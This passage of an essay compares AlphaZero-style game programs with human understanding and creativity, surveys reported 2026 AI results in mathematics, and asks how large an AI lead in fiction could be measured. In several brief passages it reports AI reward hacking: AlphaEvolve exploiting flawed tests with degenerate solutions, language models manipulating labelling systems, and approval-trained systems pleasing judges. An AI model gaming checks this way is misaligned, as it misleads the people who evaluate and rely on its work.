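Alison Hills, another philosopher, set a more demanding standard. In her account, a person who understands why something is true must believe the correct reason for it and also be able to explain how that reason supports the conclusion, explain similar cases, and draw the conclusion on learning that the reason holds.

A Go student may hear from her teacher that a ladder fails because of a particular white stone. She then believes the correct reason, but if she can't tell what would happen with the stone one point to the left, she doesn't understand why the ladder fails. Hills's standard explains what she lacks, and testing her moves in that one position probably wouldn't reveal it.

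Some philosophers reply that these are just the ordinary reliable abilities anyone needs to know a correct explanation, so understanding why is a kind of knowledge. This disagreement matters less for AlphaZero than for the student. AlphaZero often draws the right conclusions from positions, but it doesn't state explanations at all, so it fails to meet either account's conditions for understanding, for the same reason.

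The early 3-3 invasion is a harder case for the human experts. Before AlphaGo, professionals had a clear explanation of why the invasion was bad, which they could teach and apply to similar corners, but it was wrong. AlphaGo Master made the better decision but produced no explanation. By Hills's standard, neither the professionals nor the program understood why an early invasion works. People came closer to understanding it after 2016, when they could study the program's moves and work out the reasons themselves.

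A player's fluent explanation can also be a poor guide to how they chose a move. The philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk argued that people don't really know their own reasons, and that working them out is as hard as reverse-engineering AlphaZero. Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"*, thought it was "not quite as difficult", because people can keep asking themselves questions. He tied comprehension to the practices of explaining and persuading, which would put AlphaZero at a disadvantage however well it played. Someone could object that this makes understanding depend on conversation, when a player who never speaks may still know what she is doing.

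### Halina's test for insight

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, took her test from research on animals, which can't explain themselves either. Psychologists who study insight in animals look for the ability to try out a solution mentally before acting and the ability to apply general facts about the world, such as the fact that wire bends, to problems the animal has never met.

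In one experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, stood on the slack, reached down for more and continued for 30 steps without a mistake, all in its first trial. A New Caledonian crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Her case is less clear, because she sometimes bent a tool and then used the wrong end. Biologists also later found that these crows make hooked tools in the wild, so she might have been following a routine of her species.

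Halina concluded that AlphaGo can try things out mentally. Its tree search explores what might follow a move without playing it, and can lead the program to choose a move that it would not have chosen from past experience alone. But AlphaGo does not meet the requirement for general knowledge, because everything it has learned concerns one version of one game. She said the same of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

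The comparison with mental planning is a good one, but it gives the programs too much credit in one respect. The raven had to learn for itself how string behaves, whereas AlphaGo's designers gave it a perfect description of how every move changes the board. MuZero, which learned its own model, is closer to the raven. The requirement for general knowledge, on the other hand, may be unfair to the programs, since nobody tests a grandmaster's understanding of chess by asking her to retrieve a bucket with a wire. General knowledge matters for Halina's question, which was whether AlphaGo solves problems as animals do. A better test of whether a player understands a game is how well the player copes with changes to that game.

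### Changing the game

A network trained on chess can't play Go. Its input has room for an 8-by-8 board and its outputs are chess moves, so it can't represent a Go position or move. We can learn little about understanding from this failure, because it comes from the network's input and output format. A chess grandmaster who had never seen Go would also lose badly, but she could learn the rules and play a legal game the same afternoon.

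Smaller changes to the rules are a better test of whether AlphaGo understands Go. Halina reports that it can't successfully play variants that differ from ordinary Go in only a few details. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player who occupies all four corner points receives extra points. In the Korean variant bangneki, the loser pays a fixed sum for every 10 points of the losing margin.

To see why, suppose that a player has to choose between a safe move and a risky one, and that bangneki stakes count only complete tens:

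| Move | What happens | AlphaZero's value | Average winnings in bangneki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wins by 5 points every time | +1.00 | 0 |
| Risky | Wins by 25 points in 80% of games, loses by 5 in the rest | 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60 | 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 stakes |

AlphaZero would choose the safe move because it learned to predict who wins, not by how much. A person who had just heard the new rule could see that the safe move earns nothing.

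The designers could program the new scoring into AlphaZero's search without retraining the network, because the rules are separate from the network's weights. That would help near the end of a game, where the search can reach finished positions and score them correctly. Earlier in the game, the search would still depend on the network's value estimates, which were learned under the old rules. The program would need to learn from new games to play the opening well.

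KataGo plays on several board sizes and under more than one set of scoring rules because its developers included these variations in its training. This makes it more useful, but a fair test of understanding would need a variation that the training did not include.

Halina writes that human Go players can typically understand these variants and adapt to them, which is very plausible, but she doesn't cite an experiment. Tournaments in Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position, provide some evidence. Wesley So won the first official world championship in 2019 and Hikaru Nakamura won the next in 2022. Both were already among the best players of ordinary chess, so their skill evidently carries over. But tournaments only compare people with one another, and the same people could still win if every grandmaster played 300 rating points worse from a shuffled start. There is no human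 figure to compare with the small chess network's loss of about 500 points.

Dennett discussed the same variant, then called Fischer Random Chess, in 2007 and thought it far from clear whether people or computers would benefit more. He expected the side that relied more on rote memory to suffer. Halina mentions research suggesting that human experts rely on it a good deal. Chess professionals use familiar systems of play that reduce the need to look ahead, and Go players at every level use joseki. People are also prone to functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, participants had to attach a lit candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few thought of emptying the box and tacking it to the wall as a shelf.

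People probably adapt better than programs to a new rule, because they can read it and reason from it before playing a game. How much better is unknown, but researchers could find out by inventing a rule for a board small enough for a computer to solve, giving it to strong players and a trained program at the same time, and counting each side's mistakes against the solution.

### Was Move 37 creative?

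Creativity raises a similar problem because a program might produce an original move without anything like an original thought. The philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea or product creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished between combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring an existing way of thinking, and transforming that way of thinking so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

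Move 37 meets the basic definition of creativity because it was new enough to shock professionals, who now accept it as reasonable. David Silver, in the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, argues that the learning process is also creative. He describes the result of self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another. Dharna and colleagues use such cases to argue against the view that a trained model can only fill the gaps between its examples.

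Halina goes further and credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity. Boden defines a way of thinking as something that belongs to a social group, and AlphaGo changed how the Go community thinks. Besides Move 37, Halina cites the giant crawl, a joseki that AlphaGo came up with. In it, a player moves along the second line again and again, despite the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat". She suggests that proverbs help people learn but also make their ideas rigid, and that AlphaGo avoided this rigidity.

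She is right about the effect, but the effect doesn't show how AlphaGo found the move. AlphaGo always chose from a space that the rules had already defined. Its search tried a move that the policy network rated as very unlikely, and got good results. In Boden's terms, that is unusually thorough exploration. The transformation took place among the players, who had to revise their beliefs, though the early 3-3 invasion is a better example of this than Move 37, which only added an exception to a rule.

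Lee Sedol had called AlphaGo creative. In a later comment that Halina quotes, he said it had shown that moves humans "may have thought are creative, were actually conventional". If he is right, AlphaGo's play was surprising partly because people had been exploring so little of the game.

The opposing view is that Move 37 came from search, not creativity. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes an earlier case from chess. He was shocked when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn, because he expected such a move from people but not from a machine that counted material. Such a move isn't a real sacrifice if the program has calculated far enough to find that it will win the pawn back.

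That explanation doesn't work for Move 37, because most of the game was still to come and no search could follow every continuation to the end. AlphaGo had to rely on its value network and on quick sample games to judge where the move might lead. Using search doesn't count against creativity either. Plaat recalls learning as a student that computers could never do anything new because they are deterministic, and then working on programs whose moves seemed new and even creative, though they had only a search function and an evaluation function. People also solve problems by coming up with possibilities and rejecting most of them. But AlphaGo showed no sign of knowing that it had broken with convention, beyond the low probability its policy network gave the move, and it couldn't have told the players which of their beliefs to give up.

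### A judgement for each sense

If understanding means performance, the programs do understand ordinary games of Go, chess and shogi better than people, and match results support this. But "they understand better" then means only "they play better", which is equally true of an endgame table in chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. The claim can't support a conclusion about other fields.

The programs have some grasp of their games. Their networks evaluate unfamiliar positions well without any search, and researchers who altered activity inside Leela's network changed its moves in the ways they had predicted. An endgame table has nothing comparable. Much less evidence supports the claim that the programs' grasp is better than an expert's. It clearly was in some positions, as with the early 3-3 invasion. But KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which persisted despite attempts to correct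 it, is strong evidence against the claim. The failure with new rules is weaker evidence against it, because we lack measurements for people. The programs evaluate the positions they usually meet better than experts do, but they are worse at detecting when a position is unusual.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't explain their moves, because their output includes no reasons that someone else could learn from. The grandmaster study suggests that AlphaZero's network contains teachable material, but people had to turn it into lessons.

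## Do the results carry over to mathematics and science?

AlphaZero's results can tell us something about mathematics or science only if those fields share the features of board games that made self-play work. Four of these features matter most:

1. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate every move and its consequences.
2. A verifier, meaning a procedure that scores an answer correctly without human judgement, decides the result. In Go, the rules do this.
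3. Attempts are cheap, so a program can play millions of games in training.
4. The program always has an opponent of equal strength, because it plays itself. Each side wins about half the games, so the results help to separate good decisions from bad ones. A program that lost every game would learn very little.

The essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) gives a longer list of what makes Go easy to learn, including that it has no chance or hidden information. It argues that the only hard thing about Go is the huge number of possible continuations.

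Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting the same conditions. Mathematicians write statements and proofs in a programming language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

| Condition | Formal mathematics | Program design | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules a computer can simulate | Yes | Yes, by running the program | Partly: simulators leave things out |
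| Verifier | Yes, if someone has stated the problem correctly | Often: tests measure speed and output but can miss errors | Partly: measurements are noisy and may need interpretation |
| Cheap attempts | Yes | Usually | Rarely: an experiment can take weeks and use up materials |
| Opponent of equal strength | No | No, though a new program can compete with the best one so far | No |

The lack of an opponent is a serious problem in mathematics. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two beginners produce a result to learn from. But a program that fails a million times to prove a famous conjecture gets the same score for every attempt. To learn, it needs problems that it can solve some of the time.

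Laboratory sciences differ in how well they can be simulated. Dharna and colleagues mention a program that learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. Its designers could train it in a simulator first, because physicists can calculate the plasma's behaviour well enough. Nobody has an equally good simulator of how a new drug will affect a patient.

### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether one AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and many specialised tools, which no single project could replace. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more.

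In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his position. The program used none of what people had learned about Go over the centuries, and it played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and a single laboratory built it without buying components on the market.

Hanson replied that computer science had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people, and linear regression makes better predictions than people in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these tools, and expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of these tools. After earlier progress in Go, he had argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large jumps are rare and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

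Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He suggested that Hanson's side could now argue instead that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn quickly. He asked them to state this assumption explicitly and look for evidence against it.

AlphaGo Zero is no test of that assumption, because its training needed no facts beyond the rules of Go. The assumption is plausible in laboratory science, where researchers can gather facts only as fast as they can run experiments, but much less plausible in formal mathematics.

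Language models later provided some support for each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the MIRI essay, said that much of it also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and a lot of computing power to beat more specialised programs. Yudkowsky was surprised by how little complexity such systems needed. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had emphasised and AlphaGo Zero had not used.

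### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding its results), argue for extending AlphaZero's approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that a new generation of AI systems will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience, because what can be learned from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

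The argument builds on Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own intuitions into programs, and that methods that learn with large amounts of computing power keep overtaking those programs.

For fields without a verifier, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements of the world. A program that designs materials could get a higher reward for a stronger material, and one that works on climate change could get a reward based on carbon dioxide levels.

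This solves only part of the problem. A laboratory can test many samples of a material, but there is only one atmosphere, it takes years to respond, and many other things affect it. A measurement can also differ from what people want. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter, which might hide things in the wrong cupboards. This can't happen in Go, because the only aim is to win under the rules.

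### AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind built three systems that took parts of AlphaZero's approach beyond games.

AlphaTensor (2022), AlphaZero's closest relative in mathematics and science, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

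DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A shorter game therefore gives a faster method, and researchers can confirm by ordinary arithmetic that the method works.

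AlphaTensor found a way, new to experts, to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It also reduced the record for 5-by-5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 98 to 96, and the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon used its solution to reach 95.

AlphaProof (2024) searched for proofs in Lean, whose proof checker took the place of the rules of Go. It started with a network that had learned from human text and formal proofs, then improved by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. It had no opponent to practise against, so it generated variations of a hard problem and practised on those first.

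AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants had. The proofs added no new theorems, since Olympiad problems already have solutions. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark them, was impressed by a construction that was far from obvious.

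AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for computer programs. Language models suggest changes to existing code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It uses no self-play, and the language models don't learn from the scores. But like AlphaZero, it combines a network that suggests promising options with a search that keeps the ones that work.

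AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Unlike AlphaTensor's method, it isn't limited to special arithmetic. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A search this strong needs tests without loopholes. The mathematician Terence Tao, who later worked with the system, reported that it was very good at exploiting mistakes in the tests, for example by finding degenerate solutions that a careless test accepted.

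### Mathematics in 2026

General-purpose language models overtook these specialised systems in 2026. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The problems' authors already know the answers, so a high score shows that a model can match experts but doesn't show that it has discovered anything.

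Open problems are a better test, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. AI later produced new solutions. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős.

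On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by a model it had not yet made public, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model (TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026)). That is a success rate of about 9%, if all the claims hold. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

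OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Not all of the proofs hold. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three that were withdrawn and 14 that needed repairs within four days, though they note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

Neal McBurnett, who doesn't claim to understand the mathematics, ran all the Lean proofs in the release and found them internally consistent (McBurnett 2026, in *After the heroes*). This check doesn't show whether the statement proved in each file is the famous problem or an easier one that looks like it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the original problems.

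Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects the reactions of several mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. Some questions were so specific that other mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. If so, some of these problems were open mainly because nobody had posed them before.

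The table compares these results with other major claims from the same autumn.

| Result | Announced | What people outside the project had confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations (fluid flow), a version with an outside force | 8 September | A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof differs from the paper but probably still solves the problem |
| 372 open problems | 6 October | The Lean proofs run; experts found errors in some of the others |
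| Yang–Mills theory (particle physics) is mathematically sound | 26 October | Five physicists, convened by OpenAI, matched the Lean statement to the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis (prime numbers) | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof |

A certificate doesn't automatically cover the accompanying paper, as the mismatch in the first row shows (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). For Yang–Mills, the five physicists published about a million lines of Lean, but nobody has released the model's 1,147-page written proof. They said they didn't claim to fully understand it (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

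### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be. Many mathematicians consider this the most important problem in their field.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct after four checks:

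1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

These checks are much stronger evidence than anything available for a disputed move in Go, where analysts can only check the move with another strong program. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

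Alpöge said he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge said that he replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

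The mathematician Kit Yates suggested that the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37 (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Both shocked experts, but AlphaGo chose its move alone. Steven Strogatz, by contrast, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

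A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, said that it used a completely different approach and had no major gaps. The draft is 900 pages long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and mathematicians were still checking it in late November. If the proof holds up, Claude's advantage over human mathematicians on this problem was mainly speed.

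### New ideas, or skilled use of known ones?

In March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account suggests something slightly different, a new way to use a connection that was already known. Mathematicians had known for decades that Stepanov's setting resembles the whole numbers, and many had hoped to transfer proofs from one to the other.

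Other results also build on human work. The Yang–Mills proof uses techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that with ten Balabans it "would have been done by the 1990s". He expected the second half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, to remain unsolved for a long time. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created (72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article).

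The Navier–Stokes result is harder to assess. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, but OpenAI denied it.

Some results did overturn expert opinion. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any program can solve certain problems, but OpenAI announced a disproof in October. This resembles the early 3-3 invasion in Go, where a program also contradicted a belief that experts held without proof. Leech and colleagues found that most of the 372 results in the October release were arguments that cover every case, and only 78 were counterexamples.

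Much excellent human mathematics is also "skilled use of known ideas", so this is not a low standard. But nobody can say yet how many new ideas these proofs contain, because few people have understood them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett).

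De Toffoli and Duede conclude that the AI results aren't proofs, since a proof has to give people insight. Their definition captures what mathematicians usually want, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, describes the change more usefully. Until recently, checking a proof meant following it, so convincing people that a result was true also meant explaining why. Lean can now check a proof without anyone following it, so a result can be shown to be true without being explained.

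AlphaGo Zero fell short of understanding, in the sense of explanation, because it gave no reasons for its moves. Alpöge's Lean proof gives a reason for every step, and Lean has checked each one, but the proof still falls short because people can't learn much from it.

This may be temporary. Experts have already worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. One mathematician called its implications "staggering" (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Tao has argued that mathematicians should now give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well.

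### Models that started from human text

Unlike AlphaZero's games, the mathematical results of 2026 can't show what a machine would discover from the rules alone. Dharna and colleagues explain that modern language models first learn to predict vast amounts of text from the internet, then improve at tasks such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. Their training therefore starts with text that includes human textbooks, papers and proofs. In this respect they resemble AlphaGo Lee, which also imitated people before it surpassed them.

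Researchers disagree about how much the second stage of training adds. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models, the versions that had only learned from text. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

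pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a test has two problems:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with 1 attempt | 3% | 30% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did far better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models could solve more problems when given enough attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, and sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

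Two replies challenged this. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, pointed out that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model was given.

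The second reply fits what happened in Go. AlphaGo Zero's first network played at random and would never have played a professional-level game by luck, so reinforcement learning can create abilities that were not there before. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to develop them, and the training runs Yue and colleagues examined were short by comparison.

The disagreement also depends on how many attempts should count. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof. The claim that a base model "already had" an ability is therefore meaningful only for a number of attempts that somebody could run and check. The claim is reasonable if the model solves a contest problem within 256 attempts. But a base model would not write 17 million correct lines of Lean in one go in any feasible number of attempts, so the later training,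 the repeated use of the proof checker and Alpöge's direction must together have added a great deal.

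## How large could the gap become in the arts and other judged work?

People have to read a novel and judge it themselves, because it has no verifier like the rules of Go or a proof checker, and they often disagree. This limits how large a lead over human writers anyone could measure for a machine, whatever the true lead is.

### What a preference can measure

Suppose that readers compare a machine's story with a person's, without knowing which is which, and that 75% prefer the machine's. We can treat each comparison as a game and turn the Elo formula around:

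lead = 400·log₁₀(share preferring the machine/share preferring the person)

The ratio is 3, so the lead is 191 points.

Now suppose that the judges choose at random 40% of the time, because they are tired or can't see a difference. A text that is always better wins the other 60% of comparisons and, on average, half of the random ones. Its win rate is therefore 80%, or 241 points, and no improvement to the text can raise it. If judges choose at random a share r of the time, the highest possible win rate is 1 − r/2.

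| Random choices | Highest possible score | Largest measurable lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 points |
| 20% | 90% | 382 points |
| 40% | 80% | 241 points |
| 60% | 70% | 147 points |

AlphaGo Zero's rating was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's. Judges' comparisons could show a lead that large only if the judges chose at random no more than about once in 2,000 comparisons. Human judges are much less reliable than that, so a lead as large as the one in Go could exist in fiction without appearing in their comparisons.

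Even experts judge the same work inconsistently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

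Researchers can reduce the noise by using more judges. If each judge picks the better text 80% of the time, the majority of a panel of nine picks it 98% of the time. The measured lead rises from 241 points to about 680, although the texts haven't changed. But a larger panel removes only random mistakes. If a fifth of readers really prefer slower stories, a thousand judges will still split 80 to 20.

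### Why the gap might become large

Machines have not stopped improving on reaching the level of the best humans. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long programs took to pass through the range of human skill at several tasks. In Go, they took longer than is popularly thought. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs already played better than beginners by 1987 but passed the best players only in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the same range.

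Programs improved faster at other tasks. They took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts (2020). At sorting photographs into categories, they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

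Go programs took only four years to get from Crazy Stone's win with four handicap stones to AlphaGo Master's even-game win over the top-ranked player. Chess programs kept improving for at least a decade after they passed the best human players. These tasks all have correct answers or clear winners, so they are weak evidence about novels. But if writing follows the same pattern, a system that has just caught up with good novelists could be well ahead of them a few years later.

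Nothing suggests that the best human writing is close to the best possible either. Professional Go play had plateaued for 66 years before AlphaGo, and that could easily have looked like a limit. Novelists also work under restrictions that have little to do with the art form. They can read only so many books in a lifetime, and they can't write a thousand versions of a chapter and test each on new readers.

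A machine could do that, but the testing would be slow and expensive. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, which a computer could score by the rules of Go without paid judges. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, paid their judges $75 for comparing ten pairs of short excerpts. At that rate, 4.9 million comparisons would cost about $37 million. A large AI company could afford this, but the judges' opinions would be noisy and would cover passages of a few hundred words rather than whole novels.

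### Why it might stay small

A Go program can win without anyone understanding its moves, but a novel that baffles its readers has failed with them, even if some ideal reader would admire it. A machine that writes for people therefore has to stay within what they can follow and enjoy, which may leave much less room to surpass the best human authors than there is to surpass the best Go players. This limit can shift as audiences learn to appreciate unfamiliar work, much as Go players came to accept the early 3-3 invasion, though people learn slowly and have to do the learning themselves.

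Readers may also stop noticing improvements. A reader who enjoys two excellent stories could pick between them almost at random, which would hide any difference in quality, just as draws in chess hide differences between strong players.

People also care who made a work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) tested this by having readers rate ten poems on a seven-point scale. Readers who knew nothing about the source gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. Ratings were 0.81 points higher when the researchers told readers that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written the poems. If the two effects add up, honest labels would shrink the AI's lead from 1.12 points to about 0.3.

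Whether this counts against the machine depends on what makes a poem valuable. If only the words matter, the 0.81 points reflect prejudice, and a fair test should hide the author. But if part of a poem's value is that somebody felt something and decided to write about it, hiding the author leaves out something readers reasonably want, which a machine can't supply by writing better. I expect this second view to matter more for a love poem than for a thriller. Neither view implies a limit on how good the words themselves could become.

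The most serious problem is that a system trained on human approval may learn to please its judges instead of getting better. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulated labelling systems to make their performance look better. Less dramatically, if readers usually reward a smooth sentence and a hopeful ending, the system will produce more of both, and its approval ratings will rise whether or not the stories improve. The studies below include several examples of judges who could be pleased this way.

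### Fiction

The most careful comparison so far is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which tested AI models against 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers judged the passages without knowing their source, and never saw their own. Another 516 college-educated people also judged the passages.

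The researchers first gave the models the same instructions and 20 sample passages that the writers had received. The trained readers strongly preferred the human versions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, and the human text won 82.7% of the time. The general readers chose the AI text in 50–62% of quality comparisons, depending on the model.

The researchers then trained a model, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This reversed the experts' preference.

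| Judges | Question | Chose the AI text | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 58% | 56 |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 70% | 147 |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 182 |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 80% | 241 |

By majority verdict, the experts preferred the better-written text 62% of the time rather than 58%, which would raise the lead from 56 points to 85.

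Noise in the general readers' votes could be hiding a larger lead. Their agreement on quality was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Suppose that each reader chose at random half the time and otherwise always recognised the better text. To win 70% of the votes, the AI would then have to write the better text in 90% of pairs, a lead of about 380 points. Differences in taste could produce the same low agreement, so this calculation shows only how large a lead noise could hide.

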